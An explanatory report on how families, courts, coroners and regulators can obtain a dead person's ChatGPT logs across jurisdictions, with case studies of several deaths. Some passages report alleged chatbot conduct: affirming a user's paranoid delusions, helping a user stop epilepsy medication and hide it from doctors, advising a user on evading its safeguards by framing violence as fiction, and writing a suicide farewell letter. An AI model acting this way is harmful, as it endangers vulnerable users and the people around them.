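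Only some Canadian provinces have passed a law on fiduciaries' access to digital information. Saskatchewan's Fiduciaries Access to Digital Information Act took effect in 2020, and Prince Edward Island and New Brunswick have passed their own versions. Ontario had none as of 2025. Under the Canadian approach, an executor in Saskatchewan who wants a chatbot log does not need to know whether a prompt is a communication or a stored file, which is the hardest question in American law. But the controller of the data is again OpenAI's US company, which can be expected to raise the Stored Communications Act against a foreign executor as it would against an American one.

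Section 40.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy law fits the sister's case unusually well. It allows a business to give a dead person's spouse or close relative information that could help them grieve, unless the dead person refused in writing. A provider can still decline, but it cannot claim that privacy law forbids disclosure. Very few other statutes treat grief as a sufficient reason for disclosure.

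### The United Kingdom and Brazil: no general right yet

British data protection law covers only living people, because section 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 defines personal data as information about a living individual. Parliament has not provided for access to dead people's data as Italy and Spain have. A personal representative can apply for a dead patient's health records under the Access to Health Records Act 1990, but no equivalent statute covers online accounts. Coroners have separate powers.

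The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law on 2 December 2025 and covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, probably won't give relatives access to a dead user's conversations, despite the hopes it has raised. English law traditionally recognized two kinds of personal property: physical objects and rights enforceable in court. Under the act, a thing, including a digital one, is not barred from being property merely because it is neither. This mainly helps owners of crypto-tokens. The act does not list what counts as property or require any company to give relatives access to an account.

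A chat log is unlikely to qualify for the new category, because judges have tended to treat information as something that people know and copy, whereas a token can have only one holder at a time. The copyright in what the brother wrote passes to his estate, but owning the copyright in a text does not entitle anyone to a copy that someone else holds. His executor's best argument might be the German one, that the contract survives his death and includes the right to read the conversations. The argument is plausible because English law allows many contractual rights to pass to an executor, but OpenAI could reply that its terms make the account personal.

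British families have occasionally succeeded in getting access. In 2019 a county court in London ordered Apple to give Rachel Thompson access to her late husband's photographs. A county court's order does not bind other judges, so a family that wanted a ChatGPT log would have to bring a new case against OpenAI, which is based in California.

Van Kempen and colleagues count Brazil's general data protection law among the statutes whose rights end at death. The courts have begun to develop an alternative through inheritance. In September 2025 the Superior Court of Justice considered a case in which the administrator of the estate of victims of a 2016 plane crash wanted to find out what was on their tablets. The court approved a separate procedure in which a specialist examines the material in confidence and the judge decides what the heirs may receive. Heirs cannot receive content if disclosing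 it would violate the privacy of the dead or of others.

The BGH thought it unworkable to have a specialist sort the log in this way. It costs money and exposes the whole log to a stranger, but it suits a family that disagrees, since a mother might accept a specialist's reading more easily than her daughter's. A bill to reform Brazil's Civil Code, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would keep private messages from heirs unless the dead person had allowed access or a judge authorized it. Brazilian lawyers would then face the same question as American lawyers about whether a conversation with software is a message.

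The table assumes a personal ChatGPT account and a user who left no instructions.

| Country | Who can claim the chat log | What they can get | OpenAI company responsible for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Heirs | The account, at least to read | OpenAI Ireland |
| France | Heirs | Data useful for the estate, and family souvenirs | OpenAI Ireland |
| Italy | Anyone with their own interest or protected family reasons | A copy, or deletion | OpenAI Ireland |
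| Spain | Heirs, family and de facto partners | The content, or deletion | OpenAI Ireland |
| China | Close relatives | A copy, or deletion | None; a Chinese provider |
| India | Nobody under the data act | Nothing; a named person may get a summary or deletion from May 2027 | OpenAI OpCo (US) |
| Canada | Executors, in some provinces | Access to contents by default | OpenAI OpCo (US) |
| United Kingdom | Nobody by general statute | Whatever a court orders | OpenAI OpCo (US) |
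| Brazil | Heirs, through the probate court | What the judge releases | OpenAI OpCo (US) |

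## How do chat logs come out in lawsuits after a death?

A family that cannot get a chat log from the provider or through estate law may still get it by suing. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant evidence during a stage called discovery. In a case over whether a chatbot contributed to a death, the log is usually the central evidence. The people suing do not need the dead user's consent, and some of them never knew the user.

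Families need a legal claim to get chat logs through the courts. Some of the families who have sued OpenAI since 2025 already had the conversations and quoted them in the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Others had only fragments and had to show that they had a case before they could see most of the evidence for it.

### From the complaint to the log

In most US states, a death can lead to two kinds of claim. A wrongful-death claim compensates the survivors for their own losses, such as the dead person's financial support. A survival claim is one the dead person could have brought. It passes to the estate, and the personal representative usually brings it. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, a wrongful-death claim belongs to the spouse or domestic partner and the children. If there are none, it goes to whoever would inherit without a will. The man in the example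 had no wife or children, so his parents could sue, but his sister could not while either parent was alive.

Wanting to know what was on her brother's mind does not give the sister a legal claim. California has a procedure for securing evidence before a lawsuit, but people may not use it to find out whether they have a case. If the parents suspected that ChatGPT had given their son dangerous advice, they would need some basis for that suspicion, such as a screenshot he had sent to a friend.

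The duty to preserve evidence begins when a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which is often before anyone files it. A lawyer's letter that names the account and describes the death makes it hard for the company to deny that it knew. If OpenAI then lost the log through carelessness, a federal judge could order steps to repair the harm. The judge could tell jurors to presume that the log was unfavourable to the company only if OpenAI had meant to deprive the family of it. The family has the same duty, so parents who are thinking of suing should not wipe their son's phone or type into his account.

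In federal court, discovery normally waits until the lawyers for both sides have met to plan it. The family can then request the log, and OpenAI has 30 days to produce it or object. The request must be relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. A company that has asked the judge to dismiss the suit may also ask to postpone discovery, and if the judge dismisses the suit for good, the family may never see the log.

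Discovery does not make the log public. Judges often issue a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. The order in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI bars recipients from disclosing material without permission or using it commercially, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Many protective orders also require each side to return or destroy the material when the case ends, so parents who obtained their son's log this way might have to give it back.

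The public can generally read court filings, so if a lawyer attaches chats to a motion, whoever wants them kept secret must ask the judge to seal them. In California's federal courts, they usually have to show compelling reasons if the filing bears on the merits of the case. The mother in the example would prefer that nobody read her son's conversations, but a lawsuit in her own name could put them in a public court file.

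### Adams and Soelberg

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had posted dozens of videos on social media in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. The videos showed the chatbot agreeing with his belief that people close to him were plotting against him.

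First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in December 2025. Its lawyers worked from the videos, which covered only a fraction of the conversations. The bank alleged that OpenAI knew what ChatGPT had written about Adams in the days before the killing and would not share it.

The bank argued that, under OpenAI's own terms, the chats did not belong to the company and had therefore become the property of Soelberg's estate. It said OpenAI had refused the estate's request for them. The bank alleged that OpenAI relied on a separate confidentiality agreement and never explained why that agreement should prevent the estate from using the chats. OpenAI declined to comment when Ars Technica asked about the refusal.

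Owning the words does not by itself oblige OpenAI to supply a copy. Soelberg lived in Connecticut, which has adopted RUFADAA, so his representative would ordinarily have to show that he consented to the release of message contents. But a confidentiality agreement would not normally keep the chats out of discovery, because a judge can order the company to produce them and use a protective order to keep them confidential.

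Emily Lyons, the representative of Soelberg's own estate, filed a separate suit in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December 2025, about three weeks after the bank sued, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Lyons alleged that ChatGPT had assured Soelberg that he was not crazy and had convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, according to Courthouse News.

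OpenAI asked the federal court to put Lyons's case on hold while the state case went ahead. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. A federal court may give way to a parallel state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, and Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. Both suits include wrongful-death and survival claims, but the state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and the federal case on whether it contributed to the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026).

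The ruling did not concern the chats directly, but it lets Soelberg's estate pursue its own discovery before the Adams case finishes. Lyons may also be able to consent to the release of the chats on Soelberg's behalf. Adams's estate cannot, so the bank has to rely on the court to order their release. If Lyons obtains the log under a protective order, the bank may still need a judge's permission to use her copy.

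### Families who already had the chats

Matthew and Maria Raine got their son's ChatGPT conversations from his phone and did not need OpenAI's help to read them. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in California in April 2025. His father searched the phone for an explanation and found months of chats. The parents printed more than 3,000 pages and quoted them at length when they sued OpenAI that August.

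OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the parents had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It filed transcripts with the court under seal and said publicly that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The public could not check that number, though the parents could by using their own copy of the chats.

Under evidence law, if one side shows the court part of a document, the other can generally insist on the passages needed to understand it. This protects against selective quotation when both sides have the whole text, as they apparently did in the Raine case. Adams's estate cannot ask for a particular missing passage, because it does not know what Soelberg's other conversations contain.

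Discovery also lets the company request information from the family. In the Raine case, OpenAI asked for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial, along with any photographs, videos and eulogies. Parents who sue over a private log can expect similar requests about their own records and their child's life outside the chatbot.

The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, had a far larger record. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that they sued OpenAI and Altman in California in October. They allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily dose of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero and, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*, advised her to hide the changes from her doctors. No court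 has tested these claims.

The complaint draws on more than 270,000 messages, so the parents evidently had the log, or most of it, before they sued. Reading one message every ten seconds would take more than 750 hours, so any complaint based on a log that size has to be selective. OpenAI could therefore raise the same objection about context that it raised against the Raines. But Wan's parents could answer it from the log, and they could describe what had happened without first winning a dispute over access.

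### When the user harmed strangers

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, and she had opened another account.

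The victims' families and the survivors have no authority over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's estate. They claim that OpenAI was negligent towards them. There were 37 claims once the survivors had joined, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit in the federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that day that OpenAI had refused the government's request for the chats, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral to the police and that the company's leaders rejected it.

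Within days, the public could read some of the conversations anyway, when the American magazine Mother Jones published an account of them. It included ChatGPT's advice on getting round its own safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The magazine did not reveal its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). Mother Jones published a second article in November. The journalist, Mark Follman, was still seeking answers from OpenAI after the first, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

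In September, OpenAI tried to stop the suits from going ahead in California, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, partly because many of the witnesses and records were there. The families replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful-death claims would let some of them recover little more than funeral costs.

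On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It argued that constitutional free speech rights protect conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. It also asked the court to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the sealing request on 3 December. She ruled that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's access to court records, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She considered a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations. A leak can therefore weaken the case for keeping the rest of a log secret, even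 if neither side in the lawsuit was responsible.

OpenAI had also cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Corley observed that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. In more than a month, nobody in British Columbia had come forward to assert a privacy interest. She also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, which is a weaker finding than a ruling that the Act never covers chatbots.

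Corley allowed only narrow redactions. Advice on making explosives and other weapons will stay out of the public file for now, and the lawyers have two weeks to propose how to seal it. The plaintiffs must already have had the logs, presumably through discovery. They had also asked her to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused because ChatGPT's responses to a user who described herself as a minor with mental-health problems were a central issue in the case. Intimate parts of a log can therefore become public if the lawsuit is about them.

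The release is due on 8 December. The small technology site Paktechstan reports that the plaintiffs will file amended complaints that day that quote the chats at length, and that argument over the complete logs will follow (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). If so, the public will first see passages chosen by the people suing OpenAI, and the company will have its own reason to want more of the log released.

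### How much can a court compel?

The largest order for ChatGPT logs so far came in a copyright case, not one about a death. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details.

OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the news organizations' work. It compared the order to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. Wang refused to reconsider in December. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when the logs were de-identified and covered by a protective order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). In a brief of 10 December, OpenAI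 (2025) called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information" that a US district court had ever required, and argued that it was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He found that no authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method of production. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found the privacy interests in that case far greater (National Law Review). In March, Wang ordered the production of another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

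A family can argue that if 20 million strangers' conversations are proportionate to a copyright claim, one user's log is hard to call excessive in a suit about that user's death. Stein's ruling also helps a family that wants the whole log rather than only the chats OpenAI's search selects. The comparison is weaker on privacy, because removing names somewhat protects people in a sample of 20 million but does almost nothing for a dead user named in the title of the case.

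The sample may well include conversations of people who have since died. Nobody has to tell their relatives, who would learn nothing from the sample because they could not identify the dead person's chats.

The copyright case also shows how hard it is to check whether a company has kept everything it should. The news organizations asked for sanctions against OpenAI in 2026, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing tools that could search them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Large publishers have had to spend years arguing about what OpenAI retained. A single family will find it harder still, so it has good reason to send its preservation request early.

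A court can also require OpenAI to produce one person's chat logs within days. In April 2026 a woman sued the company, alleging that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A bereaved family would usually not have such an urgent reason.

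Some chats may stay protected no matter who requests them. In a private lawsuit in New York, Justice Rhonda Fischer cancelled a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and preparation for litigation, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). If the brother had used ChatGPT to prepare for a dispute with his landlord, his estate might be able to keep those conversations from the landlord. But the law is unsettled, because the federal judge in the Heppner fraud case refused to protect a defendant's chatbot conversations.

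### Does OpenAI release logs selectively?

Adams's estate accused OpenAI of a pattern of concealment. In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the court the transcripts and complained that the parents had left out context. A few weeks later, it was accused of refusing to release Soelberg's transcripts. The table lists what OpenAI did in the main disputes and the reasons it gave.

| Dispute | Who wanted the log | What OpenAI did | Its stated reason |
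|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Nobody needed it; the parents had the chats | Filed transcripts under seal and publicly described part of their contents | The parents had quoted selectively |
| Adams and Soelberg | Both estates | Refused, according to Adams's estate | A separate confidentiality agreement |
| Tumbler Ridge | Victims' families, survivors and British Columbia | Refused the province's request, then tried to keep the chats sealed | Stored-messages law, provincial privacy law and the police investigation |
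| Newspapers' copyright case | News organizations | Objected until the judges ruled against it | Users' privacy and the size of the request |

OpenAI has a reasonable defence to part of the charge, because its record looks more like a general reluctance to disclose than a practice of releasing helpful logs and withholding harmful ones. The Raine filing gave the parents nothing they didn't already have, and the company sealed the transcripts. In the other three disputes, it resisted disclosure to people who did not have the chats, including newspapers with no connection to any death. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

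The facts of each case weaken the stated reasons. Protecting Soelberg's privacy is a weak reason to refuse his own estate, though the interests of people he mentioned might justify some redactions. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI cited the interests of authorities that had not asked for its help, one of which was suing it. OpenAI may have had good legal advice for taking a different position each time, but it has not published a rule that would let a family predict how it will respond.

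The Raine case also shows an advantage OpenAI has over almost everyone else. It could announce how many times ChatGPT had recommended help while the conversations themselves stayed sealed. The company also controls the only complete copy of them, unless the family found one on a phone.

A better test of the charge that OpenAI releases logs selectively would be a case in which a family without a copy requested a log that turned out to help the company. The charge would be much stronger if OpenAI readily released such logs but fought requests for damaging ones. No such case has become public, perhaps because a family that received a reassuring log would have little reason to sue.

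## How can coroners, police and regulators get the logs?

Public officials can obtain a dead user's chats without suing anyone, but most of their powers exist for investigating crimes. In the United States, OpenAI requires a warrant to hand over the text of a conversation, and a judge needs evidence of an offence to issue one, so a coroner, whose job is to establish how someone died, may be unable to get the text. Britain has a separate route for the deaths of children, but Parliament designed it for social media and it covers only some chatbots.

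Officials are more useful early on, because they can make a company stop deleting data without going to a judge. In the first month after a death, this may matter more than getting a copy of the logs.

### What OpenAI gives to governments

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers requests from law enforcement and other representatives of government agencies, so a county medical examiner should be able to use it. It does not apply to users or parties in lawsuits, which excludes the sister and her lawyer.

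A US agency needs at least a subpoena, a demand for records that many agencies can issue without a judge, to get information other than content. That presumably includes the name on the account and the dates of use. The agency needs a warrant "or equivalent" to get the chats themselves. Either way, it has to identify the account, the kinds of records it wants and the period they cover, so someone must first find out which email address the dead person used.

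OpenAI may also disclose data without legal process in an emergency, if it believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. This exception rarely helps once the user has died, though it might apply if a dead gunman's chats could identify an accomplice.

OpenAI normally notifies the user before it gives data to a government. A dead user cannot object, though a relative with the password to the user's inbox might see the notice.

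Authorities find it harder to get logs from a company in another country. OpenAI's Irish company requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law, and authorities outside Ireland must generally go through diplomatic channels. OpenAI's American company will sometimes accept a foreign order if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and complying is consistent with US law. Otherwise the foreign authority has to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, a formal request from one court to another, or an agreement that lets its investigators approach American companies directly. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements with the United States, but they cover only serious crime.

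Having the logs preserved is much simpler than getting them. If a government agency makes a valid request, OpenAI's American company keeps the user's data for 90 days and will extend that once for another 90. The Stored Communications Act requires providers to keep records for an agency that is still seeking a court order or other legal process. OpenAI's Irish company also accepts preservation requests, but its policy gives no period.

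### When there is no crime to investigate

If the brother died of an overdose, police looking for the person who sold him the drugs could ask a judge for a warrant for his chat log, which might well help them. If he took his own life, or died of an illness he had been asking ChatGPT about, the log might explain more about the death, but the police would probably have no offence to cite in a warrant application. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in many places, so they could pursue that if there were signs that someone else was involved.

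The powers of American coroners and medical examiners vary by state. Some can issue subpoenas, but a subpoena to OpenAI gets them only account records, not conversations. With the family's help, they may be able to get the conversations by examining an unlocked phone or by asking the personal representative to consent to disclosure, though consent alone does not oblige OpenAI to release the chats.

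The same gap exists in England, as the family of Julian Sweeney, known as Jools, has documented in detail. Jools died at home in Gloucestershire in April 2022, aged 14. The police officer in charge asked TikTok for his data, but TikTok would not release it without a court order. She could not get one because she was not investigating an indictable offence (one serious enough for a Crown Court trial). She searched his phone by hand, without training in digital forensics, and knew of only one of his TikTok accounts. The inquest that September lasted less than half an hour.

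His mother, Ellen Roome, sold her business to investigate the death herself. She told TikTok about two more accounts in April 2024, but by then the company had deleted some of the data on how he used the app. It had done so under its ordinary retention policy, before anyone told it he had died. It still had his login records and lists of videos he had liked. In July 2026 the High Court ordered a new inquest in *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026), because the first inquiry had been insufficient and there was new evidence. TikTok did not oppose the application.

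The judges did not find that social media had contributed to the death, and they had other grounds for reopening the case, including witnesses whom the police had never interviewed. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026), written by barristers, warns against generalising from the case. But a coroner cannot know whether the data matters before seeing it, and the barristers argue that this makes it difficult to justify not looking.

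### Britain's rules for the death of a child

Coroners in England and Wales have long had wide powers to demand evidence, but they have struggled to get it from foreign technology companies. The best-known case is Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London. Her family's lawyers and the coroner fought for five years to see the content she had viewed online, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights welcomes Data Bill changes on access to data for child inquests*. 5Rights campaigns for children's rights online and worked with bereaved parents to change the law.

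Since April 2024, section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* has allowed a coroner investigating a child's death to send a formal notice to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can then require online services to supply information. Ofcom can ask what the child saw, how the service came to show it, how the child responded, and what the child wrote or uploaded. It can also ask about a living person's account if, for instance, that person bullied the child. Coroners in Northern Ireland and procurators fiscal, the Scottish officials who investigate deaths, can use the power too.

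The second result was a way to stop deletion. The government had planned to limit it to suspected suicides, and 5Rights reports that ministers dropped this condition. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Ofcom has had a duty since 30 September 2025 to issue a data preservation notice when a coroner asks for one. The Chief Coroner's guidance, published in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (2025), sets out the steps:

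1. The coroner writes to Ofcom with the child's name and date of birth, any known email addresses, and a list of the services that may matter.
2. Ofcom sends each service a notice, and the service must keep whatever it holds about the child.
3. The service keeps the data for a year. The coroner can extend this by up to six months at a time, as often as necessary.
4. If the coroner wants to see the data, he or she makes a separate request to the service or through Ofcom.

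The guidance urges coroners to act early, even when the family is unsure which services the child used, because some companies delete data very quickly. Coroners have to watch the dates themselves, and the company may delete the data if they miss one.

Coroners used the new power slowly at first. They made 26 preservation requests in the last three months of 2025 and 93 between January and 29 May 2026, according to Ofcom's reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026). The requests came from only 18 coroners' areas, so most areas sent none, and several requests can concern the same death. Ofcom counts all 119 notices as complied with, but a company that looks for an account and finds none has presumably complied too. Coroners made only 13 requests for the information itself from April 2024 to May 2026.

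Roome wanted preservation to be automatic. She told SoGlos, in *'No platform gets a free pass'*, that she had fought for this since the companies refused her access to Jools's data, and that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, phoned her on 13 February 2026 to promise it. On 27 January, a minister was still objecting that automatic notices would cover children who died of cancer or in road accidents, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The government's compromise let coroners exclude deaths where the data was irrelevant. In the March debate, the peer sponsoring a rival amendment called that exception too broad.

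Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, known as Jools' Law, requires a senior coroner in England and Wales to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17. The coroner need not do so if the death requires no investigation, or if satisfied that the child's internet use is not relevant to it. The coroner's notification triggers Ofcom's notice to the companies. As of late July 2026, the main duty had not yet come into force.

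Jools' Law also cuts the first holding period from a year to six months. A notice issued in April 2022 would have preserved Jools's data until that October, a few weeks after the inquest, or longer if the coroner had renewed it. Automatic preservation would have given the coroner data to examine before the inquest, but would not by itself have kept it until Jools's mother asked TikTok for access in 2024.

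### Does the British route reach chatbots?

It applies to a chatbot only if the service falls under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers services that let users share content with one another, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Ministers also described such services as "unregulated" under the Act in Hanson and Levitt's *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026).

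ChatGPT searches the web, so it probably counts as a search service. Character.AI lets users publish characters for others to talk to, which suggests it is a user-to-user service. A companion app that only talks to its owner could fall outside the Act, although a lonely teenager might tell it more than they tell any other service. A company whose chatbot only occasionally searches the web could argue that the Act covers those searches but not the rest of the log.

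Access to chatbot logs matters to many families. Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

The Crime and Policing Act, passed in April 2026, also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services through regulations. In a later briefing, *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expected the government to use this power. But the power is aimed at illegal content, so regulations could require a companion app to block such content without requiring it to give information to a coroner, unless the drafters include that duty.

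Ministers can also make regulations, which may matter just as much, listing services that must receive a preservation notice whether or not the coroner names them. They had not done so by September 2025, so coroners had to think of each service themselves. A coroner who asks parents about "social media" could easily miss ChatGPT.

Even a regulated provider may refuse to disclose the chats. The guidance warns that foreign law can limit what Ofcom obtains, and the company responsible for British users of ChatGPT is American. The US Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, restricts disclosure but does not stop a company from keeping data, so OpenAI could obey a preservation notice and still contest the request that follows. Parents might avoid such a dispute by becoming their child's personal representatives and consenting to disclosure.

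None of this would help the sister if her brother had lived in England, because he was an adult, aged 34. A coroner could write to OpenAI directly, but would struggle to enforce a demand against a company in San Francisco. Ofcom can prepare a report for an inquest into an adult's death, but it cannot use section 101 to gather evidence for it. It had not issued any such report by July 2026.

### The United States, Canada and Australia

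Virginia tried a different approach in 2013, after a 15-year-old killed himself and his parents could not get into his Facebook account. Its law allowed a dead minor's personal representative to take over the child's agreement with an online service and consent to disclosure. This addressed the federal problem of consent, but Virginia later replaced the law with its version of RUFADAA, under which parents need evidence of a dead child's own wishes before they can see the child's messages.

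Coroners in Canada and Australia can demand records even when there is no suspect. Ontario's Coroners Act, for example, lets a coroner inspect records relating to the dead person if the investigation requires it. But as in Britain, OpenAI's American company decides whether a foreign order is good enough. Even after the mass killing at Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI refused to give British Columbia's government the shooter's chats.

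Regulators may investigate the same company for a different purpose. In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety (*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). Such an inquiry could show how the company's safeguards work, or how often they fail. It is unlikely to produce one man's log, because OpenAI requires a warrant for user content. Even if it did, the states would have no obvious reason to give the log to his sister.

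### What is gone by day 30

If the brother in the earlier US example deleted one conversation five days before he died and used a temporary chat on the day of his death, OpenAI would ordinarily keep both for up to 30 days.

| Day | What happens | What OpenAI may still hold | Who could stop the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | He deletes a chat | The deleted chat, for up to 30 days | Nobody else knows about it |
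| 5 | He dies | The deleted chat, for up to 25 more days; the temporary chat, for up to 30 | Police or the medical examiner |
| 20 | His family finds a receipt from OpenAI | The deleted chat, for up to 10 more days; the temporary chat, for up to 15 | The same officials, if the family asks them; perhaps a lawyer |
| 30 | The limit for the deleted chat passes | The temporary chat, for up to 5 more days; all saved chats, memories and files | For the deleted chat, nobody |
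| 35 | The limit for the temporary chat passes | Saved chats, memories and files | For the temporary chat, nobody |
| 60 | A court appoints an administrator | Saved chats, memories and files | The administrator can protect only what remains |

Thirty days is normally the maximum, so either chat could disappear sooner. A note in ChatGPT's memory can remain after the chat it came from is gone, so the family might learn that he had discussed a subject without being able to read what he said.

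On day 20 the sister should write to OpenAI herself and ask the medical examiner or the police to send a preservation request the same day. OpenAI has promised to honour a valid request from an agency, but it has not published any commitment to act on a relative's letter. If the police answer that they have no crime to investigate, she can reply that nobody knows that yet, and that a preservation request gives them no access to his conversations. If there are grounds for a lawsuit, a lawyer's letter can trigger the company's separate duty to keep evidence.

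If the medical examiner had written to OpenAI on day 6, the hold would have lasted until day 96, or day 186 with the extension. The administrator appointed on day 60 would still have no right to the deleted chat, because RUFADAA does not cover material the user deleted. But with the extension, the administrator would have about four months to find a legal claim, and a court could then order OpenAI to produce the chat.

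If the brother had been 15 and living in England, with Jools' Law in force, the coroner would have had to notify Ofcom by about day 13, a week before the family found the receipt. A notice to OpenAI could then have saved both chats, if somebody had put ChatGPT on the list. OpenAI would still have had to find the account, which might have been hard if he had signed up with an email address his parents didn't know about.

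## What can the logs show about harm, and what can they not show?

A chat log can show what someone told a chatbot, when they wrote it and what the chatbot answered. After some deaths, it is the only record of what the person was thinking. The log alone cannot show whether the chatbot caused the death. Researchers studying such harm also have very few logs.

### Sophie Rottenberg

In 2024 Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, left her job in Washington, travelled for the summer and then moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. She was anxious and slept badly, and her parents thought the job hunt was the cause. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She died by suicide on 4 February 2025, aged 29.

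Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, searched her daughter's text messages, search history and journals for an explanation, according to the television station WKBW. The ChatGPT conversations came to light about six months after the death, when Sophie's best friend asked to look at Sophie's laptop again, as Reiley recounts in RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*. The family got the log without making a request to OpenAI.

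Reiley shared the log, nearly 1,800 pages, with the American public radio network NPR. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes mostly everyday requests, such as help with recipes, job applications and a puppy's name. But Sophie also used a prompt popular on Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. She asked Harry about medicines and doses, and told it about suicidal thoughts that she had hidden from her parents, her best friend and her therapist.

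ChatGPT advised her to see a professional, suggested a safety plan and gave her the number of the US crisis line, 988. According to WKBW, it did this although her prompt had told it to keep everything private and not refer her to outside help. It at first refused to help with a farewell letter to her parents, but later did. Giacomazzo, in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, describes this help as editing, but NPR, which had the log, reports that ChatGPT wrote the letter.

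Reiley told the story in The New York Times in August 2025. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* quotes her main charge, that the chatbot, Harry, "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". She believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided more in real people and might be alive. She and her husband chose not to sue, so OpenAI has never had to answer her reading of the log in court.

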